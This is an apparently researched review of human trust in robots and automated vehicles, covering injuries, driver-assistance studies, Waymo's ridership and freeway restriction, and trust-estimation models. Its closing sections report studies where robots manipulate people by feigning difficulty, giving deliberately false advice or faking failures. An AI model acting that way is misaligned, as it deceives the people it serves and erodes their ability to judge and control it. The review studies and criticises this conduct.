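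The false alarms that people forgave in the nuclear research hurt nobody, but a false alarm can injure a test driver by making the car brake suddenly. Uber added a pause before emergency braking to avoid such jolts, but the pause also delayed the car's response to Elaine Herzberg. Changing how readily the car brakes reduces one risk but increases the other, so developers have to make it better at telling a child from a shadow.

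Waymo and Zoox both replied that the injuries were few compared with the miles driven. That may be true, but nobody can compare the test drivers' injury rate with that of taxi or delivery drivers without knowing how many hours the test drivers worked. According to Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers*, TechCrunch linked a rise in injuries to the companies' expansion. Part of the rise may therefore only reflect more driving.

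### What co-workers did afterwards

There is very little evidence about how an injury changed co-workers' trust in the machine. The Zoox drivers' complaints are about the best available, but they come from a few people who chose to talk to a journalist. These drivers were still driving the cars, so they evidently relied on machines they had misgivings about.

In Ionia, Holbrook's co-workers noticed that something on the line had stopped working properly, went to look for her and found her. Dozens of them filled the back four pews at her funeral, according to 12 News' *Defective robot kills factory worker; husband sues company*. There seems to be no public record of whether any of them refused to go back into the line or asked to move to another job. The same seems to be true of the workers at the plant in Goseong.

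Accident reports leave this out because inspectors want to know which safeguard failed and insurers want to know what the injury cost. Ohio's claims describe each accident in one to three sentences. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety* reports that injury databases lack detail even about how robot accidents happen, so it is not surprising that they don't cover how colleagues felt a month later. Companies facing a fine or a lawsuit also have reason to keep quiet. Holbrook's employer declined to comment on the fine, and the family's lawyer said the company would not let him inspect the line.

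Safety improvements can also hide a loss of trust. Once opening any door stopped all the robots around her workplace, technicians would have worked beside stationary machines whether they were terrified of the robots or trusted them completely. An observer would have learned little about their trust by counting how often they entered the line.

A worker's behaviour is a poor guide to trust because a technician who won't go near the robots may lose her job. By contrast, riders, and sometimes pedestrians, can avoid a robotaxi they distrust.

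Workers see their machines every day, but mostly in normal operation. A worker could clear hundreds of jams without learning that a hitch moving four millimetres can bring in a robot from the next zone. Workers depend on whoever programmed the line to protect them from that, and on their employer to train them and maintain the guards.

Temporary workers have the least experience to base their trust on. In Ohio, temporary-help agencies accounted for 114 of the robot-related claims, 98 of them from people working in manufacturing. Suresh and colleagues point out that such workers often don't know the workplace and have had too little safety training. They are probably also the least able to refuse a task.

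### Humanoids without a cage

Most of these safeguards are designed for robots that stay in one place. A fence encloses the dangerous area around a fixed arm, and a lock on the fence's door keeps the power off while the door is open. When a humanoid robot walks around a warehouse, the dangerous area moves with it.

Few humanoid robots do ordinary work so far. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports estimates by the research firm IDC that manufacturers shipped almost 25,000 in the first half of 2026 and that about 30 per cent of these went into real-world work. Most of the others went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and data-collection centres. Each of the best-known deployments involves one task in one controlled area. Digit, a humanoid made by the American company Agility Robotics, has moved more than 100,000 plastic bins at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics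 company GXO.

Agility's earlier Digit robots had to work behind barriers. On 15 September 2026 the company presented the Digit 5, which it says can work safely near people without barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot uses sensors and software to detect a person nearby and then stop or sit down, and that it gives visible and audible warnings before it moves. Sitting is sensible for a machine on legs, because one that lost power could fall on somebody. According to the same article, humanoids with legs are less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar robots on wheels.

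The public evidence for calling the Digit 5 safe is mainly this description of its design, which comes from a company with a strong reason to want the barriers removed. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, said that nobody could put 150 robots in a warehouse if each one needed its own plexiglass walls. Agility also reports more than 65,000 hours of operation at customers' sites, but those hours came from earlier models that had to stay behind barriers, so they are weak evidence of how safely a Digit works beside people. Agility's figure of about 98 per cent accuracy in moving bins at one customer's sites is also weak evidence of safety, since a robot can move every bin correctly and still injure someone.

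Even if the Digit 5 worked near people for 65,000 hours and injured nobody, its true injury rate would remain quite uncertain. By a standard rule of thumb, the highest rate compatible with that record, at 95 per cent confidence, is 3 divided by the number of hours, or about one injury every 22,000 hours. At that rate, 150 robots each working 2,000 hours a year would cause about 14 injuries a year. The true rate could be far lower, but showing that would take many more hours of operation. Engineers can establish some things sooner, such as whether the robot obeys rules on how far from a person it must stop.

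GXO and the manufacturer Apptronik plan to begin trials in 2027 that will test safety as well as productivity. If the trials succeed, they intend to deploy up to 1,000 humanoid robots over four years, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The two companies will agree on the safety targets between themselves.

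## Observed use: what people do with deployed systems

Hardly anyone has worked beside a humanoid robot long enough to show how reliance on one changes over time. Cars offer much more evidence, because many drivers use driver assistance every day and passengers take hundreds of thousands of robotaxi rides a week. Researchers can study what these people do without asking how much they trust the machine.

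### How drivers' attention slips

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, has worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on several road trials of driver assistance. In one trial, reported in *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent 29 people in the Boston area a Volvo S90 for four weeks. Its Pilot Assist system keeps the car in its lane and maintains its distance from the car ahead, but drivers must hold the wheel and watch the road. Analysts reviewed video of the highway driving and noted when drivers ate, groomed themselves, or handled a phone or the car's controls.

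Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. The table shows how much of its time each group spent distracted in this way.

| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | No automation, weeks 1–2 | No automation, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
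| C (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

Groups A and B started out more careful with Pilot Assist than without it, perhaps because they didn't yet trust it. By the second fortnight, their distraction had more than tripled. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start. These drivers did more highway driving, had newer software and received training that emphasised the system's benefits, but the study's data can't be used to separate these possible explanations.

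The increase in the first two groups was measured over very little driving. In the second fortnight, group A used Pilot Assist on highways for about an hour in total, and group B for about 36 minutes. Of the two, only group B had a statistically significant increase in overall distraction. Group A also became more distracted when driving without automation, perhaps because people got used to the car or forgot about the cameras.

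Drivers used Pilot Assist less as the month went on, and they paid less attention while using it. Group C's share of highway time with the system on fell from 44 to 24 per cent. Reliance on driver assistance therefore has at least two parts, how often people switch it on and how little they watch it, and one can fall while the other rises. Some drivers may have learned to save it for easy stretches of road, where looking away seemed safe.

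Drivers rarely took both hands off the wheel. Group A did so for 0.5 per cent of its time with Pilot Assist in the first fortnight and 6.2 per cent in the second, while group B hardly ever did. According to a correction to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), which covers an earlier analysis of group A, drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off after a month as at the beginning. In the later paper, the odds of doing so in the second fortnight were about 17 times the odds when driving without automation, and about 10 times the odds in the first fortnight. The 10-fold figure is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 3 to 33.

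A second trial shows what drivers learn during such a month. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 first-time users of such a system as they drove a Tesla with Autopilot. If the car detected no steering wheel movement for a while, it flashed a reminder. If the driver ignored that, the car sounded alarms, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

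*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) describes drivers who covered a little over 12,000 miles on Autopilot and set off 3,858 attention reminders, about one every three miles. First reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26 per cent between the first week and the fourth, while escalations to the louder alarms fell by 64 per cent. Drivers had learned how long they could look away and how to silence the reminder with a nudge of the wheel. They also spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things around the time of the reminders.

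Counting only the alarms would have made these drivers seem to be growing more attentive. The reminders are also an imperfect measure, because about half came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the average describes some drivers poorly.

These trials were small, but a larger dataset supports the link between automation and inattention. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) uses a year of driving in more than 100 Mercedes test cars, partly by employees commuting to work. Drivers looked at things inside the car for longer when the lane-centring system was on. That comparison doesn't track individual drivers over time, so it can't show whether their glances lengthened with experience.

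### From inattention to crashes

People can learn to trust a system from uneventful driving without learning where it fails. Suppose a driver-assistance system fails to react to a stopped vehicle once in every 50,000 miles, an invented figure. Someone who uses it for 10,000 miles a year has about an 82 per cent chance of getting through the year without a failure. She would be right to think the system almost always works, but if she stops watching the road, the first failure she encounters may kill somebody. She may be judging the chance of a mistake fairly well but underestimating the harm it would do, which is overtrust by Wagner's definition.

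NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes, each involving a Ford Mustang Mach-E on BlueCruise, a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road. In San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024, a driver using the car's touchscreen hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a highway at night, and the Honda's driver died. In Philadelphia eight days later, a driver doing about 72 miles an hour in a 45-mile-an-hour work zone hit a stationary car and pushed it into another, killing two people.

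Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact. In both crashes, the vehicle just ahead of the Ford had swerved around the obstacle moments earlier, so an attentive driver had a chance to react. The NTSB concluded that both Ford drivers had relied too much on the automation. It also faulted Ford's driver monitoring, which used a camera to check where drivers were looking but restarted its timer after even a brief glance at the road. A driver could pass the camera check without taking in what was ahead, much as the Tesla drivers passed the steering sensor's check by nudging the wheel.

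Only part of this evidence fits the idea that trust grows with use. The Philadelphia driver had been drinking and was probably using a phone, so overreliance was one cause among several. In San Antonio, investigators ruled out the driver's experience with his car as a factor. People can overtrust a system on their first day with it, as group C's behaviour in the Volvo trial also suggests.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which reports on a federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, counts 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit something in its path. These crashes killed 14 people. Investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the crashes, and in 59 of those it had been visible for at least five seconds. Attentive drivers usually respond in less than two seconds to a hazard they expect. In 82 per cent of the 135 crashes with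 data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

The crash files include only trips that ended badly, so they can't show how often inattentive drivers avoided a crash, or whether Autopilot crashed more often than unaided drivers. The Volvo trial observed ordinary trips, but its 8,600 miles are far too few to estimate a crash rate. The two kinds of evidence are consistent, since drivers in the trial looked away more and drivers in the crash files hit things they had time to avoid, but nobody in these studies followed a driver from the first careful week to a crash.

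A system's design affects how far drivers withdraw from driving. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that drivers used to a system that switches off when they steer were less willing to steer or hold the wheel in difficult situations. NHTSA found that Autopilot switched off in this way, while the rival systems it tested resumed by themselves. It also thought the name "Autopilot" might lead drivers to trust the car too much. In December 2023, Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot to strengthen the system's controls on driver attention.

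### Robotaxi rides before and after an injury

Robotaxi passengers don't have to watch the road, so the main sign that they rely on the car is that they book a ride. California's regulators collect monthly figures. The table shows the totals that Waymo occasionally publishes for paid rides across all its cities.

| Date | Rides per week |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| August 2024 | more than 100,000 |
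| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| February 2026 | more than 400,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 |
| November 2026 | more than 500,000 |

The first and fifth figures come from *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* (Oh). The second comes from *Alphabet’s robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone after doubling ridership* (Mathews, 2024), and the third from *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* (InsideEVs). Waymo (2026) gave the February figure when it announced new investment. The last comes from *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

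Growth in Waymo's weekly rides slowed from about 26 per cent a month in mid-2024 to between 6 and 7 per cent a month in the year to March 2026. But the number of weekly rides added each month rose from about 17,000 to 23,000. A falling percentage is normal for a growing service and doesn't by itself suggest that people were losing trust.

Ridership totals show no sign that injuries drove riders away. A Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, and Waymo's ridership doubled between May and August 2024. After a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, the company's weekly rides rose from just over 400,000 to 500,000 in about two months.

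That second increase is weaker evidence than it looks, because Waymo opened in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando in February, and new customers there could have offset a loss in Los Angeles. A fair test would compare weekly rides in the Los Angeles area alone, before and after the collision, with the same figures for a city where the news was less prominent.

Growth seems to have stalled later in 2026, since Waymo was still giving its total as more than half a million in November, though that phrase could cover a much higher number. California's figures are more exact. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week. That was a state record, but it followed what Hubbard calls a "sluggish summer".

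The slow summer overlapped with a pause in Waymo's freeway service. Without freeways, some trips take much longer, and a passenger in a hurry may choose another taxi without trusting Waymo any less. The fleet may also have hardly grown over the summer, which would have limited how many more rides it could provide. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* gives a fleet of roughly 4,000 in October, and a recall in June had already covered nearly 4,000 cars.

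A limited fleet can also hide a loss of trust. At half a million rides a week, 4,000 cars average about 18 rides each per day. If more people want rides at busy times than the cars can carry, losing some customers will shorten the wait for everybody else and leave the total number of rides unchanged. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Those miles could come from spare cars or from cars driving to their next customer, so they don't show whether Waymo has cars to spare.

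### Waymo's safety record

If Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers, then people who keep riding in them after a crash may have well-calibrated trust. By June 2026 the cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. Sataua reports Waymo's calculation that they had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

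Waymo makes this comparison by dividing the number of crashes of each kind by the miles driven, both for its own cars and for human drivers. In their published method, Waymo's researchers calculate the human rate from police crash records and estimates of mileage in the same areas, then adjust it for the streets where Waymo's cars drive most and for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. An 82 per cent reduction means Waymo's cars had about 18 injury crashes for every 100 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The figure for minor injuries depends partly on how many unreported crashes the researchers assume. People almost always report serious injuries, but there are fewer of them to count.

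Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher who worked on both the Volvo and the Tesla trials, told Sataua that these figures are incomplete evidence. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so the car a passenger rides in today may differ from those that drove many of the 270 million miles.

One reply is that most of the record is recent. Waymo had given 20 million rides by February 2026, 15 million of them in 2025, and at its reported pace it would have added about 10 million more by the end of June. At least five of every six rides would then have taken place after the start of 2025. New versions also usually keep much of the old software, and with this many rides, a large jump in minor injuries should soon be noticeable.

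The reply answers the worry that the record is out of date, but an update could still introduce a rare and serious fault that would take a long time to show up in an average over 270 million miles. Waymo could largely meet Reimer's objection by publishing the crash rate and miles driven for each major software version.

Reimer also thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. Waymo's rate of serious injury crashes is one-twentieth of the human rate, which is already more than an order of magnitude lower, but its rate for all injury crashes is only down to a little under one-fifth of the human rate, short of an order of magnitude.

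### Off the freeway without an injury

Waymo began taking passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. In May 2026, after its cars had driven into construction zones, it faced a first restriction and stopped freeway rides nationwide. California's DMV restricted its cars in November 2026, despite the company's very good injury record.

In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars because some had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). It began gradually resuming freeway rides in late July.

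On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The DMV also cited an incident on Interstate 280, where a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break, slowing all the traffic behind them. Another driver's video of it spread on social media.

The DMV changed Waymo's permit on 11 November to bar its driverless cars from freeways, and announced the change six days later. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite the earlier restrictions and fixes. The order applied only in California, but Waymo paused driverless freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It continued testing on freeways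 with specialists behind the wheel.

Waymo said that the recent incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. The DMV had nevertheless stopped trusting the cars on freeways, at least in the sense that it would no longer accept the risk on the public's behalf. It seems to have had good reason. Each new entry into a construction zone was strong evidence that the fix had failed, and the lack of injuries did little to show that the fault was harmless. Suppose, to use another invented figure, that one in every 200 entries would end with a car hitting a worker. After a dozen entries, there would still be a 94 per cent chance that nobody had been hurt.

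Waymo's overall safety figures couldn't settle the matter either, since a count of injury crashes leaves out an entry without a collision. Most of the 270 million miles were also probably on ordinary streets, because passengers had been using California's freeways only since November 2025 and the service stopped for part of 2026.

The DMV let Waymo continue on surface streets, whereas it had suspended Cruise's driverless permit entirely in 2023. This is an example of what Lee and See call specificity, since the agency withdrew its trust only in the setting where the cars had repeatedly failed. Waymo can return to the state's freeways once it shows that its cars respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. *Waymo's Robotaxi Rollout Is Losing Momentum* (Faisal, 2026), citing a Wall Street Journal report, says the freeway service was still paused in early December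 with no date for its return.

The effect on passengers' trust will be hard to measure. If rides fall in the last months of 2026, some people will have left because the news worried them and others because their trip to the airport now takes an hour. Ride totals won't distinguish the two groups, though complaints and cancellations might help.

### People missing from the ride counts

Passengers choose to ride, so ride counts describe the people who trust robotaxis most, or who at least object to them less than others do. The counts also measure trips rather than people, so the total can rise even when a frightened customer leaves, if a regular customer starts commuting by robotaxi.

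Suppose that 50,000 of a city's million adults use robotaxis, roughly the share in the Los Angeles survey. A serious crash then persuades 2,000 of them to stop and 100,000 other people never to start. If 5,000 new customers sign up in the same month, the company can truthfully report that it has more riders than ever. Trust in robotaxis may still have fallen badly across the city, and the 100,000 could matter a great deal if they vote for a council that wants robotaxis gone.

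Driver-assistance data have a similar gap, because someone who permanently switches the system off after it brakes for a shadow adds no more miles to the record. The remaining drivers still like the system, so their behaviour will make reliance look more robust than it is.

Companies could learn much more from data they already hold. Passengers don't choose which robotaxi picks them up, so it is largely chance who is aboard when one brakes violently or has a minor collision. Waymo could compare how soon these passengers book again with how soon other passengers do after similar trips in the same area that day. This would come close to measuring how a bad experience affects reliance, without staging an accident. The same method would work for injuries if there were enough of them.

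When a robotaxi stops at a crossing, its sensors can record how long a pedestrian waits on the kerb before stepping out, or whether she waves the car on and crosses behind it. If people in one neighbourhood began to hesitate longer in the week after a robotaxi hit somebody there, the company would have evidence about bystanders' trust that ride counts can't provide.

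## Models of how much a person trusts the robot

A company could check its sensor records weeks later to see how long pedestrians hesitated in front of its cars. A robot could also use such signs immediately to estimate how much a person trusts it and choose its next move accordingly.

An estimate of a person's trust could help a robot predict when that person will step in. A worker who distrusts a robot arm may stop it halfway through a job it can do well. Failing to step in when needed is more dangerous. A driver who trusts driver assistance too much won't brake when it misses a stopped car. A system that could predict this might sound its alarm earlier or slow the car down.

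### Inferring trust from what people do

Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek published one of the best-known models, OPTIMo (Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model), in 2015. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) describes it in detail. It is designed for situations where a person supervises a robot and can take over. In Xu's study, 21 roboticists watched a simulated drone follow roads, forest paths and coastlines, and took over the steering when it went wrong. They pressed buttons to report whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and rated it from 0 to 1 after each short session.

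OPTIMo treats trust as a hidden variable, a number between 0 and 1 that nobody can observe directly. It assigns a probability to each of 300 possible values and updates these probabilities every three seconds. It begins by predicting how the drone's performance has changed the person's trust:

expected trust = previous trust + b + w p + d (p − previous p)

Here p is 1 if the drone's software worked throughout the three seconds and 0 if it failed throughout. Xu fitted b, w and d separately for each person. For one participant, b was −0.0089, w was 0.0153 and d was 0.0029. Three more seconds of working software raised this person's expected trust by 0.0064, while a new failure lowered it by 0.0118. If the software then worked for the next three seconds, expected trust rose by 0.0093, offsetting most of the loss.

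OPTIMo then compares its prediction with what the person did. If they took over, low values of trust become more probable, unless they had another reason, such as sending the drone along a new route. Button presses and ratings also shift the probabilities. At a steady trust level of 0.80, the model gave the same participant a 99.6 per cent chance of taking over. By the same formula, the chance at 0.87 would be under 1 per cent. This sharp threshold may partly result from fitting ten numbers to a few minutes of one person's behaviour.

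Xu fitted the model to each participant's first five sessions and used it to predict their trust ratings in the last five. The typical error was 0.16, or 0.12 for a version that updated every 150 seconds. An older method that used the same numbers for everybody had an error of 0.14, but it needed an outside measure of performance that a working robot wouldn't normally have. When the older method was fitted to each person separately without that measure, its error was 0.32.

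Predicted and reported trust were significantly correlated for only a third of participants, although five ratings per person are too few to detect anything but a very strong correlation. The predictions also drew on the trust buttons, which participants were encouraged to press every five to ten seconds, something few workers would do all day. Interventions are a more practical source of evidence, and in Xu's data they were more closely related to trust than the software's own record of its failures.

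### Planning around trust

OPTIMo estimates trust but doesn't plan how to change it. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Min Chen, Stefanos Nikolaidis and their co-workers present a model that does both, the trust-POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a method for choosing actions when an important quantity, here trust, can't be seen directly.

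In their experiments, a robot arm and a person clear three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The arm reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or picks up the object instead. The state consists of the objects still on the table, which the robot can see, and the person's trust on a scale from 1 to 7, which it can't. The robot's possible actions are the objects it could reach for next. It observes whether the person intervenes and whether its own attempt succeeds. The team as a whole receives the reward:

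| Outcome | Bottle | Can of fish | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person intervenes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To learn how trust changes and affects people's choices, Chen and colleagues collected data from 222 people who did the task online with videos of the robot. People usually let the robot take a bottle even if they trusted it little, since dropping a bottle carried no penalty. They were much more protective of the glass. Including trust in the model improved its predictions of people's choices only slightly (a log-likelihood of −153.4 instead of −156.4, where higher is better), and the version with trust had more parameters to fit the data with.

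The plan that earned the most reward over the whole task moved the bottles first and left the glass until last. Chen and colleagues compared this plan with that of a robot that ignored trust and started with the glass, the most valuable object. The robot always succeeded in both experiments. The robot that took trust into account estimated it without seeing people's answers to the trust questionnaire.

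| | Online, with videos | In person, with a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 201 | 20 |
| Reduction in interventions on the can | 54% | 100% |
| Reduction in interventions on the glass | 31% | 71% |
| Significance of the gain in team reward | p = 0.006 | p = 0.004 |

The bottles-first robot did better in both experiments, but average trust didn't differ significantly between the two groups. Most of the benefit seems to have come from timing, because people had already seen the robot succeed four times when it reached for the glass. A robot with a fixed rule to handle fragile things last might have done just as well. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the order of the work matters than that a robot needs to estimate each person's trust.

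### When the estimate changes the plan

A smaller version of the task shows when the estimate would matter. Suppose the robot never fails but has time for only two moves. A trusting person lets it take anything, while a wary person lets it take a bottle but not the can or the glass. After seeing it move a bottle safely, a wary person has a 60 per cent chance of letting it take the glass. The rewards come from Chen and colleagues' table, but the two people's behaviour is invented.

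If the robot reaches for the glass first and the person allows it, the robot earns 3 points and then 2 more for the can. If the person intervenes, the robot learns that they are wary and takes a bottle for 1 point. If the robot starts with a bottle, it earns 1 point whether or not the person is wary, and then tries the glass.

| Plan | Trusting person | Wary person | Average if 50% likely to be trusting | Average if 80% likely |
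|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass first | 3 + 2 = 5 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Bottle first | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.76 |

The robot should start with the bottle if it puts the chance that the person trusts it below about 64 per cent, and with the glass if the chance is higher. A fixed rule would be wrong for some people, but the mistake would lose at most 1.8 points, so a better estimate of trust has limited value here.

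If the robot is bad at handling glass, however, the team is much better off with a wary person. If it drops the glass nine times out of ten, the team loses an average of 7.8 points on each attempt the person allows (0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8).

### Trust in one task and in another

OPTIMo and the trust-POMDP both represent trust as a single number, though a person may trust a robot to carry a bottle but not to drive a car. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) studied how trust carries over from one task to another. They showed 32 people a household robot that fetched objects or moved around a room, and a virtual-reality car that parked or drove through traffic. Each participant saw two successes or two failures at similar tasks, and rated their trust in the robot for other tasks before and after.

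Trust carried over mainly to similar tasks. On a scale from 1 to 7, people's trust in the household robot differed by only 0.28 points between the task they had watched and a similar one, but by 1.78 points between the watched task and a different kind of task. Success at a hard task also made people trust the robot with easier ones, but success at an easy task had less effect on their trust in it for harder ones.

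Soh and colleagues then built models in which trust depends on the task. The models use each task's description in words to place it in an abstract space, where "pick and place a can of chips" lies close to "pick and place a bottle of soda". When a person sees the robot succeed at one task, predicted trust rises most for nearby tasks. These models predicted people's trust in the robot on unfamiliar tasks better than models with one overall level of trust.

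However, people and engineers may disagree about which tasks are similar. Taking a cup from a table and taking one from somebody's hand look alike, but only the second can crush a finger. A robot using this kind of model would expect people who had seen it clear a hundred tables to trust it with the handover. They might well do so, but clearing tables is weak evidence that the handover is safe.

People also judge what a robot is trying to do. In Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, 400 people decided whether to let a simulated drone choose where to search for targets or give up points to choose for it. Half of them believed that another player was controlling the drone. The drones differed in skill and in willingness to take risks. Participants mostly noticed both, and applied what they had learned about each separately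 to new tasks. They relied more on their estimate of the drone's skill when the next task was making maps, which needed the same skill in bad weather, and more on their estimate of its attitude to risk when the next task was fighting fires.

A model that included skill and intention as well as overall trust predicted people's decisions better than overall trust alone. Participants who liked risk handed control to a drone that seemed risk-seeking, while cautious participants did the opposite. Two passengers could therefore report equal trust in a robotaxi on a questionnaire, but only the cautious one might press the stop button when it passes close to a cyclist.

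### Heartbeats and glances

Interventions are informative but may come too late, because by the time somebody grabs a robot arm, they have already stopped trusting it. Researchers have therefore looked for earlier signs of distrust in people's bodies and movements.

In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026), Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues had 14 people hold a beaker while a robot arm poured in coarse salt, which the participants believed was a hazardous chemical. The robot varied its speed, its distance from the person and its pouring height. After each new movement, participants said whether they preferred it to their favourite so far. Sensors recorded how people moved, how quickly they reacted and which way their heads were facing, as a rough guide to where they were looking. A combination of three machine-learning methods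 used differences in these measures to predict the preferred movement with 84 per cent accuracy.

That figure probably overstates how well the method works. The experiment produced only 210 comparisons, so the researchers generated 630 artificial ones and labelled each according to the real comparisons most like it. If the test data included artificial comparisons, as the description suggests, part of the method's score came from reproducing the researchers' labelling rule. Preferring one movement to another also differs from trusting the robot, since someone may prefer a faster movement because they are bored.

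The same behaviour could also mean opposite things in different people. One participant focused more on the task during movements they preferred, while another focused less. A robot that treated everyone's attention as a sign of trust would misread one of them, so it would have to learn each person's habits first. A robotaxi doesn't have time to do this with a pedestrian it encounters only once.

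*PPTP* (2025) describes a system that combines electrical signals from the heart, skin and muscles with a measure of how well a person and a robot are doing a construction task together. It sorted people's trust into three levels with over 80 per cent accuracy and into seven with 74.3 per cent. If the levels were equally common, guessing would be right about 33 and 14 per cent of the time, respectively. But heart rate also rises when someone lifts a heavy beam, so signals that track trust during one task may track effort during another.

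The need for sensors on the body also limits where such methods can work. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) discusses rescue teams whose members may never have met the robot before. Webb and Hunt consider eye tracking a possible measure of trust but note that team members would need sensors. They have also tested whether a robot could gauge trust from how closely people and robots synchronise their movements, which it could estimate during a mission.

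### Robots that win more trust than they deserve

A robot that can estimate trust and influence it could also exploit it. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) shows how this could happen without anybody programming a robot to deceive. A person and a robot are setting a table. Each scores more when there are more plates on the table and when the other carries them. An honest robot brings two plates in each of two rounds, which gives it 2.4 points and the person 4. If the person assumes that the robot's actions reflect how hard the task is for it, the robot scores more by bringing one plate and stopping. The person concludes that carrying plates is difficult for the robot and brings two. The robot then scores 2.8 points and the person 2, and the table has three plates instead of four.

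Losey and Sadigh think such behaviour could be useful in a care robot that encourages people to do more for themselves, but the same mathematics applies to less benign goals. The problem arises because the robot's goal differs from the person's, as it might if a company rewarded its robotaxis only for giving rides.

Manipulation can also arise when the person and the robot have the same goal. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that searched buildings for threats and advised a person whether to put on heavy protective gear. If the simulated person tended to do the opposite of what a distrusted robot recommended, the robot's best plan could be to deliberately give false advice. Guo and colleagues corrected this by adding a reward for gaining trust. In their simulation, which used the Beta trust model, trust rose only when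 the advice proved right, so the reward encouraged good advice. If a real robot could also gain trust by using a warm voice, the same reward would encourage that too.

The usual view is that a robot should aim for calibrated trust, not as much trust as possible. Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette (2020) take this view in their survey of trust models, *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*. Webb and Hunt propose keeping trust "good enough" for the task, which sometimes means raising it and sometimes lowering it because the robot isn't suited to the work. A third option is to give the person more control so that the task requires less trust.

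The trust-POMDP can also lower trust. Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that would probably drop the glass. It reached for the can first to test whether the person would intervene. If the person didn't, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles so that the person would be more likely to take over when it reached for the glass. Over 10,000 runs, this plan averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a plan that maximised trust.

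This shows that such robots don't always have to seek more trust, but the robot can still be accused of manipulation because it fakes its failures. Warning the person about the glass would be more honest. Chen and colleagues explain that their arm couldn't speak, but a light or a label would have been enough. Failing on purpose near people could also be dangerous.

Calibration also depends on whoever sets the rewards. With 3 points for moving the glass and −9 for breaking it, the team gains from letting the robot try only if it succeeds more than 75 per cent of the time. If a manufacturer set the penalty at −1, the threshold would fall to 25 per cent, and the same software would act to increase people's trust even if the robot dropped most of the glasses. A robotaxi company could make the same mistake by setting too low a penalty for injuring bystanders.

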